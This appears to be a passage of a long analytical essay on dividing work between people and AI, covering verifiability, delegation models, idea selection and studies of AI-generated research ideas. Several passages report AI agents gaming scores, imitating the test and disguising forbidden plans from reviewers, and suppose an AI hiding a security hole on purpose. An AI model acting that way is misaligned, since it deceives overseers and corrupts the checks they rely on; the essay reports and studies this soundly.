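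The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* calls such material privileged information, because developers may have it during training even though users lack it later. Without the key, checking the answer to a competition problem is almost as hard as solving it. This weakens the opposite rule, because one of the two reasons for it can hold when the other doesn't. An AI system may be good at a task because its developers could check thousands of answers, while a user has no quick way to check the one answer they need. The user can ask the AI to write tests from a description of the task and then write code that passes them, but the tests may be wrong too.

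Developers can also train a model without an answer key. They write a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain, and a second model grades each answer against it, which lets them reward even essays. Chen and colleagues used AI graders for some of their benchmarks. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which was then scored by an automated audit of its behaviour. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on the audit, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The audit had no fixed answer key, so training can extend beyond tasks with a single right answer.

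But training can raise a grader's mark without improving the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly and bad at working out what the user wanted. That is one commentator's impression, but one would expect it if a grader's preferences differ from the user's. A rubric can't make up for poor judgement either. In the TASTE experiment, most models did no better than guessing, even though they had the same rubric as the researchers.

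Numerical scores can mislead too. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods. In most of these cases the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a lucky score, but some agents built training data that imitated the test or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would not recognise it. None of these methods became a reported result. According to *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic have all seen agents take extraordinary measures to optimise an objective. Anyone who follows the opposite rule therefore has to examine how an agent reached its score as well as the score itself.

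### Is checking easier than doing?

Giving AI the work that can be checked saves people work only if checking an answer is easier than producing one. Checking a completed sudoku is much faster than solving it. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as long as adding them, and checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

AI researchers disagree about how much these exceptions matter. Some point to problems where the person who makes something knows more than the person who checks it. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but someone who sees only the product will struggle to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. Others reply that the maker can hand over the two primes, which makes the check easy. More generally, people who delegate work can ask for evidence along with the answer and send back anything too hard to check.

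This works well when the evidence can show that something exists. A programmer can usually confirm a security hole once someone points it out. Confirming that a program has no holes is much harder, because an attacker might try any input. If an AI system keeps reporting holes and the programmer keeps fixing them, the program gets safer, but the programmer never learns whether any are left. The problem is worse if the AI that wrote the program hid a hole on purpose, since it can put the hole where people are least likely to look.

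When AI does work that is hard to check, people may trust the results too much. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) argues that if AI does the research needed to make later AI systems safe, the results could look compelling but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, even if no system sabotages the work. People would then trust a system that isn't safe. This is a reason not to give AI a task merely because nobody can mark the result wrong, but it doesn't show that people would do better alone, since human researchers can make unnoticed errors too.

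### Where the two rules conflict

The allocation rule is mainly about the harm that errors do, and its best argument is that AI can get a slogan wrong without doing much. The best argument for the opposite rule, which is mainly about ability, is that AI is more likely to be right on tasks where developers could score its attempts. The four tasks of the team developing a product for university students show where the rules disagree.

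| | Allocation rule | Opposite rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Listing product ideas** (generative, hard to check) | AI | Humans |
| **Writing the code for the order page** (generative, checkable) | No answer | AI |
| **Checking the facts in the market summary** (judgement, checkable) | Humans | AI |
| **Choosing which idea to fund** (judgement, hard to check) | No answer | Humans |

The rules conflict on every task to which both apply. For the market summary, the case for the opposite rule is stronger, because AI is likely to be good at comparing figures with their sources, and a team member can check a sample and take responsibility for the result. Keeping the whole job for a person would make sense mainly if the team wanted the practice.

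The allocation rule has the better case on the list of ideas. AI may improve more slowly at work that nobody can score, but it isn't necessarily worse than the team at thinking of products, and a poor suggestion does little harm. The team can also write its own list and combine the two.

The allocation rule doesn't settle who should make the funding choice. One reason to leave it with people is that a mistake could ruin the team, and another is that current models seem to be poor at choosing between plausible plans. The team should be cautious about its own judgement too, since the experts in the TASTE study barely agreed until they had talked.

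## How much does the ability to check change the value of delegating?

The opposite rule relies on people catching AI's mistakes, and the allocation rule relies on people throwing out its bad ideas. Two simple mathematical models show how well people have to do each. The first covers a task with a right answer, which a worker can do alone or hand to AI. The second covers a search for the best idea on a list.

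### Delegating a task with a right answer

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how often to delegate a task and how hard to check the result. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task. An institution, such as an employer, depends on the result but doesn't control these choices.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
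| d | Probability that the worker delegates the task | The worker chooses |
| s | Effort the worker puts into checking, from 0 to 1 | The worker chooses |
| p_w | Probability that the worker gets the task right | 0.75 |
| p_a | Probability that AI gets the task right | 0.65 |
| φ(s) | Probability of catching an AI error with effort s | Depends on the worker's skill |
| C_w | Cost to the worker of doing the task | 2.5 |
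| C_v(s) | Cost to the worker of checking | s |
| b_W and ℓ_W | Worker's benefit from success and loss from failure | 8 and 6 |
| b_I and ℓ_I | Institution's benefit from success and loss from failure | 14 and 12 |
| ξ | Weight of the worker's costs for the institution | 0.3 |

The probability of success is

p(d,s) = (1 − d)p_w + d p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w

Each term is one way to reach a right answer. The worker does the task correctly, AI does it correctly, or AI gets it wrong and the worker notices and then gets it right.

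If the worker always delegates (d = 1), the formula becomes 0.65 + 0.2625φ. This is higher than the worker's own 0.75 only if the worker catches more than 38% of AI's errors (φ > 0.38). The result rises from AI's 65% when the worker catches no errors to 91% when the worker catches them all, which is well above what either achieves alone.

The worker's utility is b_W p − ℓ_W(1 − p) minus the cost of the work. Working alone costs C_w. Delegating costs C_v(s), plus C_w whenever the worker finds an error and redoes the task. The institution's utility has the same form, but uses its own benefit and loss and multiplies the worker's costs by ξ. In this example, running the AI costs nothing.

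### When the worker can't check

If the worker has no way of spotting errors, φ is 0 and checking is pointless.

| | Success | Worker's utility | Institution's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Works alone** | 75% | 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2.0 | 14 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 6.75 |
| **Delegates** | 65% | 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1 | 14 × 0.65 − 12 × 0.35 = 4.9 |

Delegating saves the worker 2.5 in effort and loses them 1.4 through extra failures, so a sensible worker delegates. The institution saves only 0.75 and loses 2.6. With these payoffs, the worker would delegate to any AI that is right more than 57% of the time, while the institution would want at least 72%. When the AI's accuracy is between those figures, the worker delegates against the institution's interests without being lazy or mistaken about AI.

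The payoffs are invented, but they show that the value of unchecked delegation depends heavily on the stakes. The institution's benefit and loss add up to 26. If the total were less than 7.5, unchecked delegation would suit the institution too, because the saved effort would outweigh the extra failures. Brainstorming counts as safe in the flowchart and the modes of chatbot work for the same reason.

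An uncheckable task in this model still has a right or wrong answer, like a forecast and unlike a matter of taste. Huang and colleagues extend the model to graded work, such as reports, by replacing the probabilities of success with expected quality.

### Sudden switches

The worker's utility is linear in d, which ranges from 0 to 1, so the best choice is nearly always 0 or 1. This leaves three ways of working: doing the task manually, delegating it without checking, and delegating it with checks. A small change in skill or cost can make a worker switch abruptly from one to another.

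In the example, φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where α is the worker's skill at checking. A worker whose work cost is above 1.4 always delegates, but checks only if α is high enough. At a work cost of 2.5, the worker starts checking when α passes 0.18, but the institution is better off than it was without AI only when α passes about 0.37. At an α of 0.3, the worker checks but catches only 23% of errors, and the institution's utility is 6.25, compared with 6.75 without AI. At an α of 1, the worker catches 58% of errors, success rises to 80%, and both gain, with a utility of 4.0 for the worker and 8.5 for the institution.

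Workers who find the task easier, at a cost of 1.25, do it themselves until α reaches about 0.25, then delegate all of it. At that point they catch about 22% of the AI's errors. Success drops from 75% to 71%, and the institution's utility falls from 7.1 to 6.2. The slight improvement in checking makes the results worse because it is just enough to make workers prefer delegating.

A better AI system can have the same effect. Suppose a worker succeeds 75% of the time, doing the task costs them 1, and they can't check the AI's output at all. They do the task themselves when the AI is right 65% of the time but delegate it when the AI improves to 70%, so success falls from 75% to 70%.

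People who check well therefore gain the most, including those who are slow at the work itself. Someone who works fast but checks badly can fall below the institution's standard after getting access to AI. The institution can address this by rewarding checking directly where it can observe it, which in the example makes more workers check and fewer do harm. If delegating part of a job has its own costs, the switches become smoother, but the losses from weak checking remain.

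*Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses a different model, in which the worker decides how long to keep checking. Below a certain error rate, checking isn't worth the effort. If AI's error rate is above this threshold, a worker who knows the rate checks until the remaining risk falls to the threshold. With a threshold of 3%, about 3% of the finished work contains an error whether AI's initial error rate was 20% or 5%. Better AI therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, while easier checking lowers the threshold and so improves accuracy. Checking also limits the time saved. If an hour's task takes 5 minutes to explain to AI and 15 minutes to check, the worker can go at most three times as fast. According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), AI is still worth using when all its output is reviewed if the task is copying details out of documents, but not if the work is mainly judgement.

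Huang and colleagues show how to fit their model to data from a clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. A reading counted as right only if it matched expert labels on all 14 conditions. The clinician alone was right in 45% of cases, AI alone in 37%, and the clinician with AI in 39%. In the model's terms, the clinician caught 9% of AI's errors and would have needed to catch 28% to do as well with AI as alone.

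A single X-ray accounts for the gap between 37% and 39%, so the 9% is very uncertain, and the paper presents it as an illustration rather than a test. The paper also leaves out cases in which the clinician seemed to overrule a correct AI answer, because in the model, checking finds only real errors. People who check AI's work also raise false alarms, so the 38% in the main example is probably too low.

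### Choosing the best of many ideas

When AI generates ideas, people choose among them rather than correct them. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, set out the usual case for generating many ideas. A new product's success depends on the best idea, not the average one. Ideas "can never have a negative value", because people can discard the bad ones, so a wide spread of quality is an advantage. An idea from a company's staff costs tens or hundreds of dollars, including meetings and overheads, while one more idea from AI costs almost nothing. They add that a great idea is wasted if someone picks a mediocre one instead, but they leave selection to future research.

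The value of selection is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. Suppose the true quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A judge gives each idea a score, also normally distributed, whose correlation with true quality is ρ. A perfect judge has a ρ of 1, and one who guesses has a ρ of 0. If the team takes the top-scored of n ideas, its expected quality is

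μ + ρσm_n

where m_n is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, prove this for AI agents that choose which program to run. The top score is on average m_n standard deviations above the mean. But scores are only partly related to quality, so an idea scoring z standard deviations above the mean has an expected quality only ρz standard deviations above the mean. Animal breeders use the same equation to predict how much a herd will improve.

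Generating more ideas raises m_n slowly, from 1.54 for 10 ideas to 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives almost the same values. The table shows the expected gain over an average idea, in units of σ.

| | 10 ideas | 100 ideas | 1,000 ideas |
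|---|---|---|---|
| **Guessing (ρ = 0)** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Weak judge (ρ = 0.2)** | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| **Fair judge (ρ = 0.5)** | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
| **Good judge (ρ = 0.8)** | 1.23 | 2.01 | 2.59 |
| **Perfect judge (ρ = 1)** | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

The benefit of generating more ideas is proportional to the judge's ability to select good ones. A good judge choosing from ten ideas gains 1.23σ, almost twice as much as a weak judge choosing from a thousand. The weak judge would need more than a billion ideas to match the good judge.

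### How good are real judges?

Under the same assumptions, a judge with a ρ of 0.2 picks the better of two ideas 56% of the time, and one with a ρ of 0.8 does so 80% of the time. In *TASTE*, researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time before discussion, which would put each researcher's ρ at roughly 0.3 if their errors were independent. Shared prejudices would make it lower.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), an AI judge scored four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The judge could tell that some prompts produced better answers than others, but this doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. Selecting answers by the judge's scores achieved 21% of the gain that perfect selection would have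 brought.

In the normal model, that share equals ρ, so a correlation of 0.27 should give a share of 27%. The shortfall may come from ties, since the judge gave equal scores in two-thirds of comparisons. Landesberg tested five AI judges on 500 prompts. Their correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.70 and their shares from 19% to 69%, close to the prediction. The reference scores were themselves proxies for quality.

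How the judge is asked can also matter. When it compared two answers directly instead of scoring each one, its share of the possible gain rose from 21% to 61%. But direct comparison did worse than scoring in a stricter test with four answers, so it isn't a reliable fix. Asking the same judge repeatedly helps only a little, because averaging removes random errors but leaves any consistent bias. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%.

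### Can people simply discard the bad ideas?

The same formula can test the claim that ideas never have negative value. Suppose μ, the average value of an idea if the team developed it, is one standard deviation below breaking even. A good judge choosing from ten ideas can then expect a profit of 0.23σ, while a weak judge choosing from a thousand can expect a loss of 0.35σ.

The weak judge could avoid the loss by rejecting the whole list. This is the right decision if they know how weak their judgement is, because at a ρ of 0.2 an idea is worth funding only if it scores five standard deviations above the mean, which almost never happens in a list of a thousand. The ideas then do no harm, but they are also worth nothing. The claim therefore holds for people who know the limits of their judgement, but not for those who trust the top score.

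The highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate true quality, and *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) analyses by how much. In the normal model, where each score is true quality plus random error, a judge with a ρ of 0.5 will on average overstate the winner's lead over the average idea by a factor of four. Sales will fall well short of a forecast based on that score.

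The advantage of a wide spread also depends on the judge, because the formula multiplies σ by ρ. A judge who guesses gains nothing from variety. Unusual ideas may also be harder to judge. According to *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), people tend to associate novelty with impracticality and rate original ideas lower, even when they say they want creativity. If more adventurous prompts raise σ by half but lower ρ from 0.6 to 0.4, the gain stays the same.

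### Similar ideas

The formula assumes that the quality of one idea is unrelated to the quality of the next, but AI's ideas may be too similar for that to hold. If ten product ideas all depend on students wanting to cook, they will tend to succeed or fail together.

Suppose the qualities of any two ideas have the same correlation, r. Statisticians can then split each idea's quality into a part that all the ideas share and a part of its own, as in *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026):

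quality of idea k = μ + σ(√r ξ + √(1 − r) ξ_k)

Here ξ and every ξ_k are independent standard normal draws. The shared part, ξ, raises or lowers all the ideas equally, so choosing between them gains nothing from it. The individual parts have a standard deviation of σ√(1 − r), so the expected gain with perfect selection is σ√(1 − r)m_n.

If r is 0.5, the gain shrinks by 29%, and the best of 100 ideas is about as good as the best of 16 unrelated ones. If r is 0.75, the best of 100 is about as good as the best of 6 unrelated ones.

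Similarity between ideas reduces the gain even more when the judge is imperfect, because the differences between ideas shrink while the judge's errors stay the same size. If a judge's ρ is 0.8 for unrelated ideas and r is 0.5, the correlation between the judge's scores and quality within the list falls to 0.69, and the gain from ten ideas drops from 1.23σ to 0.75σ, a loss of 39%. These figures concern similarity in quality, not wording, since two ideas that read alike can sell very differently.

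### Fat tails, costly trials and partial checks

The normal distribution makes huge successes extremely rare, but in some markets a few hits may earn most of the money. The distribution then has a fat tail, which makes long lists more valuable. Under a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, for example, the best of 1,000 ideas is on average about ten times as good as the best of 10, while in the normal model the gain over an average idea only doubles. This again assumes that the judge can spot the hit. If the judge's errors have the fatter tail, the top score on a long list mostly reflects a large error, and adding ideas can bring the winner's expected quality back towards the average.

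The formula also ignores the time judging takes. Going from 10 ideas to 100 gains a fair judge another 0.48σ and a weak judge 0.19σ, but both have to read 90 more ideas. Trying ideas out takes far longer than reading them. Researchers in an experiment by Si and colleagues took about 94 to 113 hours on average to carry out one research idea, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). At 100 hours each, trying out a thousand ideas would take about 50 years of full-time work.

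Combining a cheap, weak judge with a few trials works better than using either alone. If the judge picks ten ideas out of a thousand, and a trial then reveals the true quality of each, the expected gain is about 2.0σ. The judge alone would gain 0.65σ, and trials of ten ideas picked at random would gain 1.54σ. Most of the benefit comes from the trials, so a team with money to spend should probably spend it on trials before asking AI for a longer list of ideas. *NOVA* (2026) describes a similar limit on AI that searches for new knowledge. When checking takes far more resources than generating, the resources available for checking determine how much AI can discover. If the checks also accept a fixed share of false results, these can accumulate faster than genuine ones and distort what the system generates next.

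Many checks sometimes pass wrong answers or fail right ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses systems that generate several answers and submit one that passes. Suppose AI gets a task right one time in ten, and a test passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. For every 100 attempts, 9 right answers and 9 wrong ones pass, so an answer that passes has a 50% chance of being right. More attempts make it more likely that something passes, but they don't change the chance that a passing answer is right. If AI is right once in a hundred attempts, that chance falls to about 8%.

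*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found that, on mathematical problems, the more attempts AI needed before an answer passed, the more often human experts judged that it should not have passed. If the product team keeps asking AI to rewrite the order page until a version passes the tests, the team should trust that version less than one that passed on the first attempt.

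## Are AI-generated ideas good, and do they stay good once tested?

Most researchers measure the quality of AI-generated ideas by having people rate short descriptions of them, and AI's ideas often score as well as people's or better. Far fewer researchers have tested the ideas. In the main experiment where people spent weeks carrying out AI's research ideas, the lead AI had held in the initial ratings disappeared.

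### Product ideas rated by possible buyers

Terwiesch and colleagues compared 400 ideas for a physical product that would sell to university students for $50 or less. They drew 200 at random from ideas that fifty students in a 2021 MBA course had thought up on their own for an innovation contest, before chatbots were in wide use. GPT-4 generated the other 200 in May 2023. For half of these, the model received the same instructions as the students. For the rest, the prompt also included six ideas that had scored well in earlier years of the course.

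College-age Americans then said whether they would buy each product, and about 20 people rated each idea. The researchers turned the answers into a score from 0% for "definitely would not purchase" to 100% for "definitely would purchase". A separate panel rated how novel each idea was.

| | Students | GPT-4, same instructions | GPT-4, with six examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of ideas** | 200 | 100 | 100 |
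| **Average purchase intent** | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| **Ideas among the top 40** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Average novelty** | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |

GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas, so its ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to reach the top 10%. The average ratings were much closer. Quality varied by about the same amount in both groups, and if the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a gap of roughly one standard deviation between the averages is enough to produce a sevenfold advantage at the top. A score of 50% means "might or might not purchase", so the typical product from either source left buyers undecided or slightly reluctant.

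GPT-4 might have won because it writes better sales copy. To test this, the researchers had it rewrite all 200 student ideas and showed both versions to a new panel, with no rater seeing the same idea twice. The rewriting raised purchase intent by 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and the data rule out a gain of more than 2.3 points. Wording therefore explains little of the gap of 6 to 9 points. But the students had passed a selective admissions process and been trained to pitch, so GPT-4's wording might do more for other people's ideas.

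GPT-4's ideas seemed slightly less novel to raters than the students' ideas, by about four points. Novelty had almost no relation to purchase intent, so this difference would not necessarily reduce sales. The raters compared each idea with other products they had seen, so an existing product would have looked new to them if they had never come across it.

Nobody built or sold any of the products. Terwiesch and colleagues chose purchase intent because earlier research had found it was the best early indicator of a product's value, but a 70-word description can't show what the product would cost to make or whether buyers would return it. The result is also limited to one kind of task and to GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

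### What happens when researchers pool the studies

A meta-analysis converts the results of many studies to a common scale and combines them. The scale is often Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. AI working alone was about as creative as people working alone (g = −0.05, 95% CI −0.26 to 0.16). People who used AI did slightly better than people who didn't (g = 0.27, 95% CI 0.02 to 0.53), but their ideas were more alike. *Has AI Surpassed Humans in Creative Idea Generation?* (2025), a meta-analysis from Tilburg University, covered 17 studies and 115 effect sizes and found a small difference in AI's favour that was not statistically significant. AI's apparent advantage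 in originality came from a few studies with very large effects.

Large differences between tasks can average out to nearly zero. Holzner and colleagues found that AI did much better than people at thinking up unusual uses for everyday objects such as a brick (g = 0.86) and much worse at creative writing (g = −0.72). It beat laypeople by a wide margin (0.92) and fell slightly behind academics (−0.22). GPT-4 was ahead of people by 0.50, which fits the result for student products, but the Tilburg analysis found no significant difference between human ideas and those of any individual GPT model.

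The average is also less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Holzner and colleagues found signs that some studies favourable to AI were missing. A standard correction, which adds hypothetical results to balance the existing ones, moved the average from −0.05 to 0.36 in AI's favour. The Tilburg analysis showed no sign of missing studies. A single study also supplied 52 of the 100 comparisons between AI and people in Holzner and colleagues' analysis, which counted each comparison separately. Their check for undue influence seems to have removed one comparison at a time, so it wouldn't show how much the average depends on that study.

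The benefit of working with AI also varied by group. Laypeople gained a good deal (0.65), while academics and business people showed no measurable gain. This matters for the allocation rule because an organisation would mostly be giving AI to people who already know the work. However, the estimates for these groups come from few comparisons, and removing a single comparison can make the overall result compatible with no benefit.

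In the studies that Holzner and colleagues pooled, people or computer programs scored the text of an idea or story. One study had experts rate research ideas for novelty, and a follow-up by some of the same researchers examined what happened when people carried out the ideas.

### Research ideas before and after testing

In that earlier study, experts judged research ideas from an AI system to be more novel than ideas from fellow experts. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to turn ideas from the same collection into finished projects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 24 of the ideas and human experts wrote 19. Every idea proposed a new way of prompting language models, for example to reduce bias or improve factual accuracy.

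Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a randomly chosen idea from one of them, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it. They had three months to write the code, run the experiments and describe the results in a paper of at least four pages. They could change details such as the dataset, but had to keep the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average. Another 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the projects. The table compares their scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, with those the same ideas had received as proposals.

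| | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Novelty** | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| **Excitement** | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| **Effectiveness** | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| **Overall** | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Reviewers rated effectiveness before the experiments by how well they expected the method to work, and afterward by how well they thought it had worked. The score fell by 1.88 points for AI ideas and 0.05 for human ideas. Scores fell significantly more for AI ideas than for human ideas on all four measures.

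Human ideas ended up ahead on every measure, but that lead may be due to chance. When each review is counted separately, human ideas had significantly higher excitement, effectiveness and overall scores. However, four or five reviewers read each project, and reviews of the same project aren't independent. Si and colleagues also ran a sounder test, averaging the reviews for each idea to get 43 data points, and found no significant differences. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI ideas lost their lead in the ratings, but only weak evidence that human ideas were better.

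Differences in how well people did the work probably don't explain the drop. The researchers who carried out AI ideas spent less time on them than those who carried out human ideas (94 hours against 113), but they knew their topics slightly better. Reviewers gave both groups almost the same marks for the quality of their code and for keeping to the original idea. Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish. That could distort the results if people were quicker to give up on weak ideas, but only one person quit because of the idea, which was too vague to carry out.

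### Why the scores fell

Reviewers reading a proposal often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that there might be no paper if they didn't. After seeing the experimental results, reviewers found, for instance, that an AI method called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" was not much better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which hardly anyone had mentioned when reading the proposals.

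AI was also worse at planning within a budget. Six of its 24 ideas called for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to assess the results, and the researchers switched to automatic scoring to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed this change. In one case, the planned study with native speakers was a main reason for the AI idea's high excitement score, and a later reviewer criticised the project for lacking any assessment by people. But when Si and colleagues left out the six ideas, AI's scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

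The way the AI system chose its ideas may also have contributed. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) reports that the system generated about 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates until around 200 remained, expanded these into proposals and ranked them in a tournament judged by a language model. When an imperfect judge picks the best of many candidates, the winner tends to look better than it is. If the language model and the human reviewers favoured the same surface qualities, the tournament would have selected proposals that read well, and their scores would have fallen further once the ideas were tested. Si and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

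The experiment used a 2024 model and covered only prompting methods, which take few resources to test. Its results may not apply to products or to ideas that need a laboratory or years of data to test.

### Ideas that only look new

A rating of novelty depends on what the rater has read. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-generated research documents contained plagiarism and to look for the sources. The documents were 36 new proposals made with the system from the earlier ideation study, four examples published in that study, and ten papers by a system called the AI Scientist.

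For 24% of the documents, the experts found that the method matched existing work step for step or borrowed a large part of it without credit, and the original researchers confirmed this. The figure rises to 36% with the cases left unconfirmed because those researchers didn't reply. One of the published examples proposed measuring a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph", the same technique that an existing paper had called a "weighted adjacency matrix". Reviewers in the ideation study had missed the match.

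Software did not reliably detect copied proposals. Language models recognised about 89% of deliberately copied ones when given the original, but only 51% to 69% when they had to search for it. Neither the commercial service Turnitin nor an academic search tool caught any of the 36 copied proposals they were given.

People told to look for plagiarism may overestimate it. In four cases the original authors lowered an expert's similarity score by two points or more, and the published figures reflect these changes. A bigger weakness is that the experts examined no human proposals. Human researchers also reinvent existing methods without citing them, so the study can't show that AI does this more often. It does show that experts can rate an idea as novel when a published paper already contains it. Finding that paper proves the idea isn't new, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove the idea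 is original.

### What newer models add

No one appears to have repeated Si and colleagues' experiment by having people carry out ideas from 2026 models. The newer evidence comes from comparisons with published papers and from tests that AI systems run themselves.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared models' ideas with those in 11,683 published papers. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably led to it, gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, and asked each model for a new idea. Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of the ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. The models also combined existing methods far more often, while researchers more often replaced one faulty part of a method. Two of the models proposed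 even more connections when allowed to reason at length before answering.

This shows that AI's ideas are different in kind, but not that they are worse. Connecting two fields can be valuable, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher than the human papers on how precisely its ideas identified the obstacle to overcome. The human ideas also had an advantage because they came from finished papers. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* points out that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the researchers started with. They had tested and revised their ideas, while each model had a single attempt.

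*IdeaTaste* asked experts to compare AI proposals with papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected chance of success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst, which is evidence against their being opportunities researchers had overlooked. However, the experts were comparing untested plans with research that had gone well enough to be written up. Some of the models were also cheaper versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the strongest current models might do better.

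*The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) compared 912 economics papers written entirely by AI with 41 human-written papers from two leading journals. Language models scored a summary of each paper's idea and, separately, the paper's execution. The human papers were 2.23 standard deviations ahead on ideas and 0.90 ahead on execution, and Li attributes 71% of the overall gap in quality to the ideas. That share is hard to trust because the models that scored the ideas had learned from the prestige of the journals that published earlier papers, and every human paper in the comparison came from a prestigious journal.

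When AI can test its own ideas, the results are more favourable. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) tested several models' ideas for improving two AI training tasks, using GPT-5 to write and run the code. The best of 50 ideas from the open model Qwen3-235B beat the standard solution on both tasks.

The same research also shows that an idea's test results depend partly on who implements it. On one task, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas ran successfully when Claude wrote the code, but only 42% of the same ideas did when GPT-5 wrote it. *IdeaScientist* (2026) makes the general point that the result of carrying out an idea depends on both the idea's quality and the skill of whoever does the work. A failed project may mean that the idea was bad or that someone else could have made it succeed.

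In Chen and colleagues' experiment on faults in small language models, AI agents' best methods beat the best ideas of researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The experiment also shows how often human ideas fail. For three of the seven faults, none of the researchers' ideas scored above zero without making the model worse at general tasks.

Keeping only the best of many attempts may explain why AI does well in these tests and poorly in the experiment by Si and colleagues, where every idea counted towards the average, including the failures. With an automatic test, the average hardly matters as long as one idea in fifty works. AI's ideas are therefore most useful where trials are cheap and quick, which is also where someone can check the results. This fits the opposite rule better than the allocation rule.

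### The laboratory study that MIT disowned

For about six months, some of the most striking evidence on AI and ideas came from a company's materials laboratory. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper about an AI tool at a firm with more than 1,000 researchers. Teams with the tool supposedly created 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations, The Decoder reported. The paper also described scientists spending less time thinking up materials and more time judging the AI's suggestions. That is close to how the allocation rule would divide the work, and the paper seemed to support it with measured results from a real workplace.

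After people raised concerns about the paper, MIT held an internal review and announced in May 2025 that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and none in the truth of the research (*Assuring an accurate research record*, 2025). MIT asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the preprint site where it had appeared and from the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, which was considering it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who were thanked in the paper, said that nobody should rely on its findings. Privacy law prevents MIT from publishing the outcome of the review, so MIT didn't say in its statement what was wrong with the data.

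By then, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress had both referred to the paper, so its claims may survive in documents that people still read. Its figures are not evidence for or against the allocation rule. Scientists who use AI may well spend more of their time judging ideas, but this paper is no evidence that they do or that AI makes them more productive.

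### What ratings can show before a test

A rating measures only part of what makes an idea good. Purchase intent shows whether a product appeals to people who read about it, and an expert's effectiveness score shows whether a plan sounds workable. A survey comes close to a real test of a slogan, because appeal is most of what matters there, but a research method or a new kind of shoe can sound good and still fail in many ways once it is built or tested.

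Ratings could still compare AI with people fairly if raters made the same mistakes about both. But in the experiment by Si and colleagues, if the scores after testing are closer to the truth, reviewers had overrated the effectiveness of AI ideas by almost two points and judged human ideas about right. Adding reviewers wouldn't have removed a bias they all shared. A similar bias could have inflated the lead of GPT-4's product ideas. The rewriting test makes persuasive wording an unlikely cause, but it couldn't show whether the products would be practical.

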